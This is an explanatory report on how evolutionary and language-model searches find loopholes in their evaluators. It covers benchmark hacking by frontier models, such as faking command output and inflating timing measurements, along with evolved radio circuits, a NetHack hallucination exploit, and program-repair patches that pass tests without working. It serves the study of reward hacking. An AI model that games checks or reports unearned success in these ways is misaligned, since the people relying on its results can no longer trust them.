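The largest survey of what models can exploit is about AI agents rather than evolution. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 tried to pass each task's automatic checks without doing the task, and succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). One task was to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. One solution replaced the command that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the expected three lines.

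The agents saw only the task description, not the code of the checks, but they were told to look for shortcuts. The survey therefore measures what models can find when they look for loopholes, which could be far more than they would find while trying to improve a program. The 16% is the share of tasks in which at least one attempt found a loophole, however many attempts that took, not the share of attempts that found one.

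Zhong and colleagues do report success per attempt for some tasks. On a KernelBench matrix-multiplication task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated successfully in 76% of 49 attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 61%. By the 1/g formula, the first exploit would take an average of 1.3 attempts for Gemini and 1.6 for Claude. Models can also cheat at high rates without such an instruction. The paper cites a 2025 finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 gamed 30.4% of its runs on a set of research-engineering tasks.

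In another benchmark, Terminal Bench, Gemini made three attempts to cheat on each of 77 tasks and passed the checks in 39% of attempts. If every task had been equally easy to exploit, it would have exploited about 78% of them at least once, but it exploited only 56%. Some tasks must have been easy to exploit and others very hard, so using an average rate in the formula would greatly underestimate the number of attempts needed to exploit a typical hard task.

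Zhong and colleagues then used the exploits to improve the checks, with three agents working in a loop:

1. A hacker agent has up to three attempts to pass the checks without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer agent patches the checks to block the exploit.
3. A solver agent attempts the task honestly, and the patch stays only if the solver passes.

The KernelBench experiment used a known correct solution in place of the solver. This let through some patches that also blocked legitimate programs and had to be loosened afterwards. After that correction, eight rounds reduced the hacking success rates of both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude to zero, although a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, had done the hacking and fixing. On Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking success rate fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. Changes to the evaluator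 alone can thus take the same model from finding a loophole in one or two attempts to finding none in 49.

The hacker in this loop could read the code of the checks, which seems to have helped it find less obvious exploits. KernelBench calculates a program's speed-up by dividing the reference program's running time by the new program's. On one task, a hacker located the reference program in memory and made it do extra work before each measurement, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Hackers that could read the code used this trick twice, while none of 49 attempts without the code found it. Zhong and colleagues don't say how many attempts the two successes took, and the true success rate without the code could still be as high as about 6%, so it isn't clear how much sooner hackers find this exploit when they can read the code.

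## Which loopholes each kind of mutation can reach

None of the 49 attempts made without the checks' code found the timing trick on KernelBench. It might have turned up within a few hundred more attempts, or not even within a million. Speed and reach are separate, since one mutation operator can be slower than another to find every loophole that both can reach, yet still find some that the other never does.

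With unlimited proposals, both kinds of mutation would find nearly every loophole, so whether a loophole is within reach depends on the search's budget. It counts as within reach if the search has a reasonable chance of finding it before the time or money runs out.

A language model has learned what sensible designs look like. That usually helps, but it could also steer the model away from loopholes that only a strange design can use. Blind mutation doesn't favor sensible designs, and the best evidence of the loopholes it can reach as a result comes from circuits that evolved on real hardware.

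### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, with a target of 25,000 cycles per second (25 kHz). As Bird and Layzell explain in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, oscillators normally get their timing from a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell therefore supplied only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could wire them together. A computer set up each candidate as a real circuit on the board and measured its output.

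Transistors wired together at random almost never oscillate, so early runs that rewarded only oscillation gave evolution nothing to build on. Layzell decided to reward a strong output as well, even if it was just noise. The score was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the average strength of the output and f its average frequency. The ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency reading rewards steadiness, and the last bracket is largest when f is on target. The constant k converts frequency to volts, with 25 kHz worth 3 volts. Each measurement consisted of 20 readings over 2 milliseconds, which is 50 cycles at the target frequency.

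For outputs at 60 Hz or below, only strength counted, so circuits couldn't earn frequency points by picking up the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity. So Layzell had foreseen that a circuit might use a signal from its surroundings, but he had guarded against only this one.

Ten of the 20 runs produced genuine oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs instead of oscillating, and those signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

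A radio needs an antenna and an input that draws almost no current. Here the circuit board's printed metal tracks were the antenna. They led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms, which an engineer would normally treat as no connection. Many of the circuits that didn't oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone held a hand nearby.

The reward for noise probably started the radio's evolution, because a circuit that amplified anything scored higher than one that did nothing. The reward mattered much less by the end. If a was also in volts, a perfectly steady 25 kHz signal of 0.05 volts would score 3.05, compared with 3.10 for a real oscillator with a 0.1-volt output. The short measurement allowed an unsteady borrowed signal to pass for a steady one.

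Bird suspected that "one sudden key mutation" let the circuit pick up radio, according to Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002). That would fit the earlier cases of blind mutation, in which exploits needed either a series of rewarded steps or one lucky change.

A language model's training data includes a lot about antennas, and the model might even suggest one if its prompt mentioned the PCs. But only tests on this particular board could show which of its tracks would pick up a usable signal. Bird and Layzell also argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because whoever writes a simulation decides in advance which parts of the world can affect a circuit. The loophole therefore depended on a physical evaluator at least as much as on blind mutation.

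Some other circuits on the same board worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to ground through it. Some of the genuine oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench lost mains power.

### A circuit without a clock

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) reported a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit evolved on an FPGA, a chip that software can rewire. Evolution could use 100 of the chip's logic cells but no clock or other timing component. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts 1 millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

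Mutation flipped an average of 2.7 of the 1,800 bits that described a circuit. Thompson ran 5,000 generations of 50 circuits and tested each circuit for five seconds, which took two to three weeks in total. The best circuit in the first generation gave a constant output regardless of the tone. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit looked perfect.

Only 32 cells mattered, and some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. The circuit still got worse when Thompson held these unconnected cells at a constant value. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. An engineer would have had no reason to include them, and a language model trained on engineers' designs probably wouldn't have either.

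The circuit did what Thompson wanted, so this was not specification gaming. But it depended on the conditions in which it had evolved, and made errors when he heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the windows. The circuit is evidence that blind mutation can exploit physical effects that designers normally ignore, as many physical loopholes require.

Thompson had to close one loophole before the experiment would work. His measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a useless circuit that just copied its input to its output earned a small score, and evolution got stuck on that circuit. The corrections he applied to the two tones differ by only 0.7%, but selection could act on even that difference.

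The run tested about 245,000 new circuits. Ishibashi's team paid 2 to 16 cents per candidate with OpenEvolve, and at that rate, generating that many candidates with a language model would have cost between $4,900 and $39,000. Language-model searches usually generate far fewer candidates, so they can reach this kind of result only if the model's knowledge lets them skip most of the steps.

### Language models that go in circles

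*Mutation Without Variation* measures how widely a language model's proposals vary without selection. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mutated a program written in a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid, then mutated the result, and so on for 300 steps. Every valid change was accepted, and no scores were given. The paper tested 50 wordings of the instruction, each on three starting programs, and compared the results with those of a blind operator that replaced a random part of the program with random code.

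The researchers counted distinct programs and distinct "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but leave out details such as whether the agent turns left or right. The table gives the averages for the blind operator and three of the wordings.

| Mutation | Distinct programs in 300 steps | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 270 | 143 |
| "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
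| "a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |

Across all 50 wordings, the median chain visited only about 10 skeletons. Short loops were common, and in one chain the model spent most of its 300 steps switching between the same two programs.

Suppose that 1% of skeletons, spread at random, allow an exploit. A chain that visits 143 skeletons has a 76% chance of including at least one of these, while a chain that visits 10 has a 10% chance. Real exploits are not spread at random. If an exploit looks like ordinary code, it may be more common among the structures the model produces most often.

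The table also shows that rewording the prompt can remove almost all of the difference. Results also vary by model. In single chains, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs and one skeleton, whereas GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons, more than the blind operator's average. The researchers never ran the programs, so some that looked different may have behaved identically. They also used a language much smaller than Python. Language models seem to have a common but avoidable tendency to produce a narrow range of programs under ordinary prompts.

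### Restored lines and overfitted scores

Real searches select among programs and usually show the model several earlier ones, and either practice might break such loops. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) looked for repetition in 121 real runs, published as the EvoTrace dataset. The runs covered four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming.

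In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The typical gap between deletion and return was five iterations, and the share of restored lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, the setting `cooling_rate = 0.99992` was deleted and restored twice.

Restoring a line can be a sensible way to undo a bad change, and blind operators sometimes undo their own changes too. EvoTrace has no blind runs for comparison. The paper's appendix also uses a looser definition of the 30%, which includes lines that differ only in their numbers and changes to comments or spacing. The figure suggests that language models waste some of their proposals, but not that any particular loophole is out of reach.

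The distance from the starting program may matter more. The best program was typically only four edits away on the programming tasks and six on the mathematical ones. These searches ran for 100 iterations each and got their results from a few large edits, while Thompson's circuit took thousands of generations of small changes.

Most edits were also of familiar kinds, and the most common was a change to numerical settings. Edits that added or removed an external library had 3.6 times the odds of raising the score, but they made up only 104 of more than 10,000 edits. A model would rarely try a loophole that needs an unusual kind of edit, even if it could easily write that edit.

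A discovery can also be partly luck. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best score and, for each one, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, and the median replay scored 76% as high as the original. They conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible. But if the parent program had already scored 90% of the new record, a replay at 76% would have been worse than its parent, so the breakthroughs may be harder to repeat than the median suggests.

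For the competitive programming tasks, the search used only the public tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of system and problem on the private tests. By their counts, nine improved on both sets of tests, nine improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, and 12 did not change on the private tests. Three of the nine losses were 16 rating points or fewer and could easily be noise, but the largest was 1,995 points. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

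Either operator can overfit a fixed set of tests without any information about the code, by repeatedly changing numbers and keeping whatever suits those tests. In a related experiment on the mathematical tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and tuned only their numerical settings with Bayesian optimisation, which chooses new values from past scores without using the code's meaning. After 24 evaluations, it matched or beat the final score of the whole run for 13 of 15 programs, although a language model had chosen which numbers to tune and over what range. Once a suitable program exists, ordinary numerical search can apparently achieve much of the remaining improvement, and the same should apply to exploits that depend on getting a number right.

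### The hallucinated Oracle

In the game NetHack, by contrast, a language model helped a search find a loophole that earlier methods had missed. The player explores a dungeon full of monsters. One benchmark task is to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down, and the agent gets no reward until it succeeds.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a second reward. They showed a language model, Llama 2, pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", and asked which was better. They trained a small network to predict these preferences and used its output as a reward. The agent then learned from a weighted sum of the two:

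total reward = α₁ × (reward from preferences) + α₂ × (reward for the task)

It succeeded about 30% of the time according to Klissarov and colleagues, or 40% in the later account by Dharna and colleagues. Yet it almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine:

1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until a yellow mold turns up. This monster's body contains a hallucinogen.
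2. Kill the mold and eat it.
3. While hallucinating, find another monster and avoid attacking it, even if it attacks.
4. Stay alive until the monster happens to look like the Oracle.

The benchmark checked only whether a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle, so it recorded a success.

An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find this exploit. Neither killing the mold nor eating it earned any reward, so the agent would have had to complete the whole routine by chance. Agents trained on the language model's preferences earned reward for progress in general. They killed more monsters and lived longer, which made the early parts of the routine much more likely.

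The agent, though, found the routine by trial and error through reinforcement learning, not by mutation. Llama 2 only judged messages before the agent's training began, and never proposed a candidate or chose a move. In an evolutionary search, its role would correspond to changing the evaluator to give credit for intermediate steps. That could help blind mutation too, much as ordinary points did with the Q*bert bug.

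The language model's knowledge of the game did not determine whether the agent would cheat. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt without much changing its meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. The NetHack case is good evidence that a language model's knowledge can bring a long exploit within reach, but it is only indirect evidence about language-model mutation.

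### Which loopholes suit which operator

A language model's advantage on exploits with several steps depends on whether partial versions score, as in the earlier two-change example, and on whether the steps make sense together.

| What the exploit needs | Operator it probably favours |
|---|---|
| Many small changes that each raise the score, with cheap evaluations | Blind mutation |
| A physical effect or a design that engineers would avoid | Blind mutation |
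| Several changes that score nothing alone but make sense together | Language-model mutation |
| Several changes that score nothing alone and follow no familiar pattern | Neither |
| One common edit | Either |

The evidence for the second row is mostly about hardware, and nobody seems to have used a language model to mutate Layzell's or Thompson's circuits under the same conditions. The third row is better supported, by the planted bugs that a language model fixed in one step and by the list that returned a false length.

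Exploits made of ordinary prose also belong in the third row. Dharna and colleagues describe a project called ACES, in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The aim was to fill an archive with every combination of skills. In a run that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that falsely listed skills as required, and the second model copied those skills into its labels. Blind mutation could copy an existing comment onto the wrong puzzle, but it would have almost no chance of writing a suitable new one.

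Dharna and colleagues argue that large models shift exploits away from low-level quirks and towards "high-level semantic descriptors". ACES fits this description, but FunSearch's complex numbers and altered memory do not. Language models seem to add new kinds of exploit while keeping some of the old ones.

One reason is that a language-model search can contain a blind search, as when AlphaEvolve evolves programs that run their own numerical search. Such a system could reach loopholes in the first and third rows of the table, and some that need both a meaningful program and an arbitrary number.

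## How often a passing result is a false one: evidence from program repair

Automated program repair comes closest to a matched comparison of blind and language-model mutation. Researchers have used blind operators such as GenProg's to repair programs for over a decade, and language models more recently. In both cases, a test suite evaluates the patches. It checks only a sample of what the program should do, so some patches pass every test without fixing the bug.

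Researchers often check whether these test-passing patches are correct, so we can calculate the share that are wrong. Most anecdotes about gaming don't give the total needed to calculate such a rate. The share of wrong patches is only a rough estimate of the gaming share, g / (g + s), because a wrong patch may be a genuine attempt at a fix that missed something.

### GenProg and a tool that only deletes code

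GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues reran the patches for *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). For 37 of the 55 defects, no patch gave the right output on all the test inputs. Some of the test scripts had ignored the program's output and checked only that it ended with an exit code of 0, the usual sign of success. The other 18 defects each had a patch that gave the right output on all the test inputs, but only 2 of them had a correct patch.

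Related systems did about as badly. RSRepair, which replaces GenProg's evolutionary search with random search, produced test-passing patches for 10 of 24 defects and correct ones for 2. AE produced test-passing patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3.

Some of the patches that Qi and colleagues examined opened new security holes, and most just removed something. Of GenProg's 110 test-passing patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as cutting a block of code or returning early from a function. This led them to build Kali, which can only remove functionality. It deletes a line or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. Kali produced test-passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as good a result as those of the systems it imitated.

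Of GenProg's 18 apparent repairs, 16 (89%) were wrong. If we count the repairs that passed the faulty scripts GenProg actually searched against, 53 of 55 (96%) were wrong.

These shares are high partly because GenProg could rarely succeed. Another repair system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the defects, but GenProg's contained only 3 of those patches. When Qi and colleagues fixed the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and repeated the runs that had produced those patches, GenProg found no patches. With s that close to zero, the gaming share will be near 100% even if g is tiny.

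### The same problem in Java

*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (Martinez, Xuan and colleagues, 2018) tested three repair systems on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java software. The systems produced 84 test-passing patches for 47 of the bugs. The researchers compared each patch with the developers' own fix and judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect. They couldn't decide about the other 12.

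Blind mutation, in a Java version of GenProg, produced only 27 of the 84 patches. Of these, 5 were correct, 18 incorrect and 4 undecided, so between 67% and 81% were wrong. A Java version of Kali produced another 22, of which 1 was correct.

The remaining 35 patches came from Nopol, which uses a logic solver to find a condition that fits the inputs and outputs in the tests. Nopol's changes are far from random and draw directly on information about the evaluator, yet only 5 were correct and 25 were definitely incorrect. Information about the tests, without much information about the program's purpose, did not reduce the share of wrong patches. Some of the incorrect patches in the study were specific to the test data. For instance, a patch might work only for 2 × 2 matrices because the failing test used one.

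Blind search can also improve. In *ARJA*, Yuan and Banzhaf (2017) redesigned GenProg's search but still reused only code from the program being repaired. On the same 224 bugs, ARJA found test-passing patches for 59 and correct ones for at least 18, so at most 69% of the patched bugs had only wrong patches. But their number may have roughly doubled, from about 20 to as many as 41.

### One search, two sources of code

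Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Evolutionary Program Repair via Code Language Model*, came closest to changing only the mutation operator. They modified ARJA-e, a successor to ARJA that takes replacement statements from elsewhere in the program and from hand-written templates. In their version, ARJA-CLM, a language model writes the statements instead, before the search begins. Both versions pick among the available statements at random, with the same population size and number of generations. The table gives the results on the 224 Defects4J bugs, with CodeLlama as the language model.

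| | ARJA-e | ARJA-CLM |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a test-passing patch | 76 | 94 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 34 | 56 |
| Wrong share | 55% | 40% |
| Average evaluations to the first test-passing patch | 272 | 159 |

The last row covers only the 57 bugs that both versions could patch.

A smaller share of the language model's passing patches were wrong here. The gap might be wider with a random operator, because ARJA-e isn't a completely blind baseline: people designed its templates for repairing bugs. CodeLlama's prompt contained the code around the suspicious line and a list of the fields and methods it could use, but no tests or scores. The model therefore couldn't have tailored a statement to this test suite, so the experiment mainly measures the effect of knowledge of code.

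The list of fields and methods seems to have helped ARJA-CLM find correct patches. Without it, ARJA-CLM found test-passing patches for almost as many bugs (95), but correct ones for only 46. The share of bugs with a test-passing patch but no correct one was 52%, compared with 40% when the list was included.

The result was reversed on a different set of bugs. Because the Defects4J fixes are public and CodeLlama may have seen them in training, Wang and colleagues also tested both systems on 100 buggy programs that OpenAI models had written for LeetCode, a programming-puzzle site, and judged the patches with private tests. ARJA-e found test-passing patches for 5 bugs, and all 5 were correct. ARJA-CLM found them for 19 bugs, but 12 of those (63%) were wrong.

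The numbers are small, but ARJA-e's avoidance of wrong patches is probably not just luck. If the 12 wrong patches had been distributed at random among the 24, ARJA-e would have avoided all of them only about 2% of the time. A likely explanation is that ARJA-e could patch only the easiest bugs. ARJA-CLM passed the public tests on 14 more bugs than ARJA-e but had a correct patch for only 2 more.

### Newer language-model systems

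Most newer repair systems don't use evolutionary search. *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes D4C, which gives GPT-4 the buggy function, its comments, the failed tests and the error messages. GPT-4 then rewrites the whole function up to ten times. On 437 bugs from Defects4J, D4C produced test-passing patches for 210 and correct ones for 180. The patches for the other 30 bugs, 14% of the 210, passed the tests but were wrong.

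The figures are similar for more recent models on the same benchmark. *BRIEF* (2026) tests RepairAgent, a language-model agent that repairs programs. With GPT-6-Luna, it produced 74 patches that passed the tests, of which 15 (20%) were wrong, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it produced 77, of which 11 (14%) were wrong.

Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench, where an agent tries to resolve a real issue in an open-source project and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. All the patches had passed the hidden tests. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 20%, and the leading agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

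*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on Claude Opus 4.8, whose patches passed the tests on 85.0% of the same 500 tasks. For each of these patches, a language model tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the developers' fix would pass. After this check, only 58.2% of the tasks still counted as solved. The paper gives the difference, 26.8 percentage points, as the share of passing patches that were overturned, but it is a share of all 500 tasks. As a share of the 425 passing patches, it is 32%.

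Language models can do much worse under a weak evaluator. In *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025), GPT-4o had to repair crashes in an operating system's kernel, and a patch passed if the crash no longer happened. The researchers read 31 patches and judged 14 (45%) wrong and 10 probably correct. The other 7 changed the right functions without properly dealing with the cause, and counting them as wrong raises the share to 68%.

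| System | Source of changes | Test-passing | Wrong | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Blind | 18 defects | 16 | 89% |
| RSRepair | Blind | 10 defects | 8 | 80% |
| Kali | Deletion only | 27 defects | 24 | 89% |
| GenProg for Java | Blind | 27 bugs | 18 to 22 | 67% to 81% |
| ARJA | Blind | 59 bugs | Up to 41 | Up to 69% |
| ARJA-e | Reused code and templates | 76 bugs | 42 | 55% |
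| ARJA-CLM | Language model | 94 bugs | 38 | 40% |
| D4C | Language model | 210 bugs | 30 | 14% |
| RepairAgent with GPT-6-Luna | Language model | 74 bugs | 15 | 20% |
| 30 SWE-bench agents | Language models | 11,041 patches | 2,184 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench | Language model | 425 tasks | 134 | 32% |
| GPT-4o on kernel crashes | Language model | 31 patches | 14 to 21 | 45% to 68% |

Averaging these rows would be a mistake. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audits 33 studies, ranging from GenProg to coding agents, and gives no overall rate because the studies use different collections of patches and different procedures. It is clear enough that language-model systems mostly have lower shares of wrong patches than blind ones, but less clear that language-model mutation is the reason.

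### Leaked answers, supplied locations and easier bugs

A model that saw a bug's fix in training may reproduce it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes such leaks from weak tests, and notes that only weak tests let a wrong patch pass. Leaks add correct patches, so they lower the share of passing patches that are wrong, even if the model exploits weak tests as often as before.

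Xu and colleagues mark Defects4J as leaked. They think the leak matters less for repair than for other tasks, because training data rarely pairs a buggy program with its fixed version. But a model could recall the answer from the fixed version alone.

Leakage would have to be very common to explain all of D4C's advantage. Suppose that without leakage, 55% of D4C's test-passing patches would be wrong, the same share as ARJA-e's. If GPT-4 would have found no test-passing patches for the bugs whose fixes it had memorized, then about 156 of its 180 correct patches must have been memorized. If it would have written wrong patches that passed the tests for those bugs, about 86 must have been. Even 86 seems like a lot, though nobody has measured how many were memorized.

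D4C also had help finding the bug, because its prompt contained the faulty function. This probably made little difference to the number of correct patches, since on the 203 bugs from the older version of Defects4J, D4C correctly repaired 84 when given the right function and 80 when an automatic tool chose the function. GenProg had some help as well, because its users had to specify which source file to repair.

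The bugs differ more. Of the 105 "defects" in GenProg's benchmark, 36 were deliberate changes to what the program did. GenProg can only rearrange existing code, so it had little chance of writing a new feature. D4C's bugs each needed changes to only one function.

Researchers also count patches in different ways. The Java version of GenProg stopped at its first test-passing patch, and for most bugs it ran only once. Wang and colleagues inspected up to ten patches per bug, which gives a system more chances to be right. Counting every test-passing patch separately can make a system look much worse. Wu and colleagues cite a collection of such patches from PraPR, a tool that mutates compiled Java code, in which 1,905 of 1,988 (96%) were wrong.

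### How hard someone looked

The share of patches found to be wrong depends heavily on the tests used to check them. An earlier project, UTBoost, also wrote extra tests for SWE-bench. Its tests reject 105 (1%) of the 11,041 patches that Yu and colleagues examined, while the newer tests reject 20%. Because the patches are the same, the whole difference comes from the tests.

Stricter tests can also reject good patches. Yu and colleagues checked their new tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the 20%. Excluding those 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or 15%.

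Another SWE-bench study, PatchDiff, shows how much can remain uncertain. Wu and colleagues reconstruct its figures:

- Of 877 test-passing patches, 68 failed when the researchers ran all of the developers' tests (8%).
- Automatically generated tests found that 260 behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input.
- The researchers read 77 of those 260 and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They were uncertain about 51.

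If every difference counted as an error, 283 of the patches (32%) would be wrong. The check on Claude Opus 4.8 also used the developers' fix as its standard, so some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable alternatives.

Most of the Defects4J figures depend on people judging patches by reading them, and people disagree. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches. Each patch received five judgments, and all five agreed for only 118 patches. Reviewers may also miss subtle errors that a well-chosen test would catch, so D4C's 14% could be too low. Stronger tests for every system would probably narrow the gap, because GenProg's share has little room to rise.

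### Wrong patches that are honest mistakes

Many wrong patches look like ordinary programming errors. In one SWE-bench task, agents had to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The password had to be text, but none of the tests used a password stored as a number. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion to text and still passed. A person could easily have made the same mistake, and Wu and colleagues point to an earlier study in which novice programmers also wrote patches that passed the available tests but failed others.

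Yu and colleagues read 100 of the patches that their tests had rejected. They classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others. Most of the rest involved wrong types or boundary values.

On a broad definition of gaming that ignores intent, all of these patches count, because they passed every test without doing the whole job. But there's an important difference between a patch that fails on unusual passwords and one that deletes the feature under test. If only blatant shortcuts count, GenProg's share stays very high, since nearly all of its test-passing patches amounted to deletions. The share for the SWE-bench agents could fall well below 20%. It's hard to say how far, because the categories describe what was wrong with the code, so a patch that recognised a test and returned the expected answer might appear among the logic errors.

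The share of passing patches that are wrong is better read as an upper limit on deliberate or blatant gaming, and it probably overstates such gaming more for language models than for GenProg. This supports the idea that informed mutation produces less gaming per success. But the idea remains unproven, because in the only experiment that kept the search fixed, informed mutation had a lower share of wrong patches on one set of bugs and a higher share on the other.

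### A lower share can mean more wrong patches

An operator with a lower wrong share can still produce more wrong patches if it passes the tests far more often, as in the earlier invented example. GenProg and Claude Opus 4.8 show this pattern. GenProg's wrong share is 89% and Claude's is 32%, but GenProg had test-passing patches for only 17% of its defects, while Claude had them for 85% of its tasks. GenProg therefore left a wrong patch that passed the tests on 15% of the defects it attempted, and Claude did so on 27% of its tasks. The benchmarks and checks differ, so these figures are not a basis for ranking the two systems, but the same arithmetic would apply on a shared benchmark.

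*BRIEF* is a cleaner example. It kept the agent, models, repair budget and inputs the same and changed only whether the agent received a repair plan before writing any code.

| Model | Test-passing | Wrong | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna, no plan | 74 | 15 | 20% |
| GPT-6-Luna, with plan | 336 | 80 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no plan | 77 | 11 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with plan | 238 | 34 | 14% |

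With the plan, both models produced far more patches that passed. The share of DeepSeek's passing patches that were wrong didn't change, but the number of wrong ones tripled. GPT-6-Luna produced more than five times as many wrong patches as before, mostly because many more of its patches passed.

The gap is larger per attempt, and language models have the higher rate of wrong patches that pass the tests. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) reports that between 21% and 56% of language models' repair attempts pass, depending on the model and the prompt. If 14% to 32% of those passes are wrong, between 3% and 18% of all attempts produce a wrong patch that passes. ARJA-e needed an average of 272 evaluations to find a test-passing patch, even on bugs it could patch. If 55% of those patches are wrong, that suggests about one wrong test-passing patch in 490 evaluations, or 0.2%. These estimates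 combine different bugs and are very rough, but the difference is at least tenfold.

Repeated attempts against the same tests can add wrong patches faster than correct ones. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which language models wrote patches and then revised them in response to automatically generated tests. The results were checked with a separate hidden evaluation.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
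|---|---|---|
| Passed the generated tests at first | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden evaluation | 50 (22%) | 58 (33%) |
| Passed the generated tests after revision | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the hidden evaluation | 64 (25%) | 71 (36%) |

Revision gave each model 22 more passing patches. Among Claude's passing patches, the number of wrong ones rose by 14 and the number of correct ones by 8. For GPT-4o, the increases were 13 and 9. An evolutionary search may go through hundreds of rounds of revision, so the share of its passing patches that are wrong could end up well above the share for a system like D4C, which samples ten patches and stops.

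## Whether the operator aims at the loophole

A wrong patch that passes its tests may be an honest mistake or an attempt to fool the tests, and the code can look the same either way. The difference lies in how the mutation operator came to propose it. An exploit can show one of four grades of aim:

- accidental: the change happens to use a loophole, and the loophole did nothing to make the change more likely
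- opportunistic: similar changes have scored well, earlier in the run or during the model's training, and the model produces more of them
- knowing: the model represents the change as something the user doesn't want, and proposes it anyway
- targeted: the model looks for a flaw in the evaluator first, then writes a change that uses it

The program that got a record score by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions could have arisen in four ways, and the finished code could be identical in all of them. The exploit was accidental if the model mistakenly wrote a loop that stopped too early. It was opportunistic if the prompt contained a high-scoring program that skipped some transactions and the model wrote one that skipped more. It was knowing if the model's reasoning included the fact that the user needed all 300. It was targeted if the model read the evaluator, found that it never counted the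 transactions, and wrote the program to exploit that gap.

"Knowing" here means that the model has information that separates what the user wants from what scores well, and produces the exploit anyway. It doesn't imply consciousness. A targeted exploit is usually also knowing, but not always. When Liu and colleagues told models to "hack this system and find a loophole", for example, a model that searched for a flaw was doing what the user wanted.

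### Why blind mutation can only be accidental

A blind operator's chance of making a change doesn't depend on what the change would achieve. A loophole therefore can't make the operator more likely to produce an exploit, so its exploits can only be graded accidental. GenProg would have generated edits that delete its answer files just as often if the evaluator had ignored those files. The failing tests influence where GenProg edits, but not whether it picks an edit that would pass them without fixing the bug.

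A blind search can look purposeful. Suppose mutation is equally likely to make a simulated creature taller or shorter, and selection keeps only the taller ones. After ten successful mutations, the surviving line has grown taller ten times in a row. Ten fair coin flips all land heads once in 1,024 tries, so the surviving line alone suggests that mutation favors height. But on average, mutation also produced ten shorter creatures, which selection discarded. Only a record of every proposal, including the discarded ones, would show that the mutation operator was unbiased.

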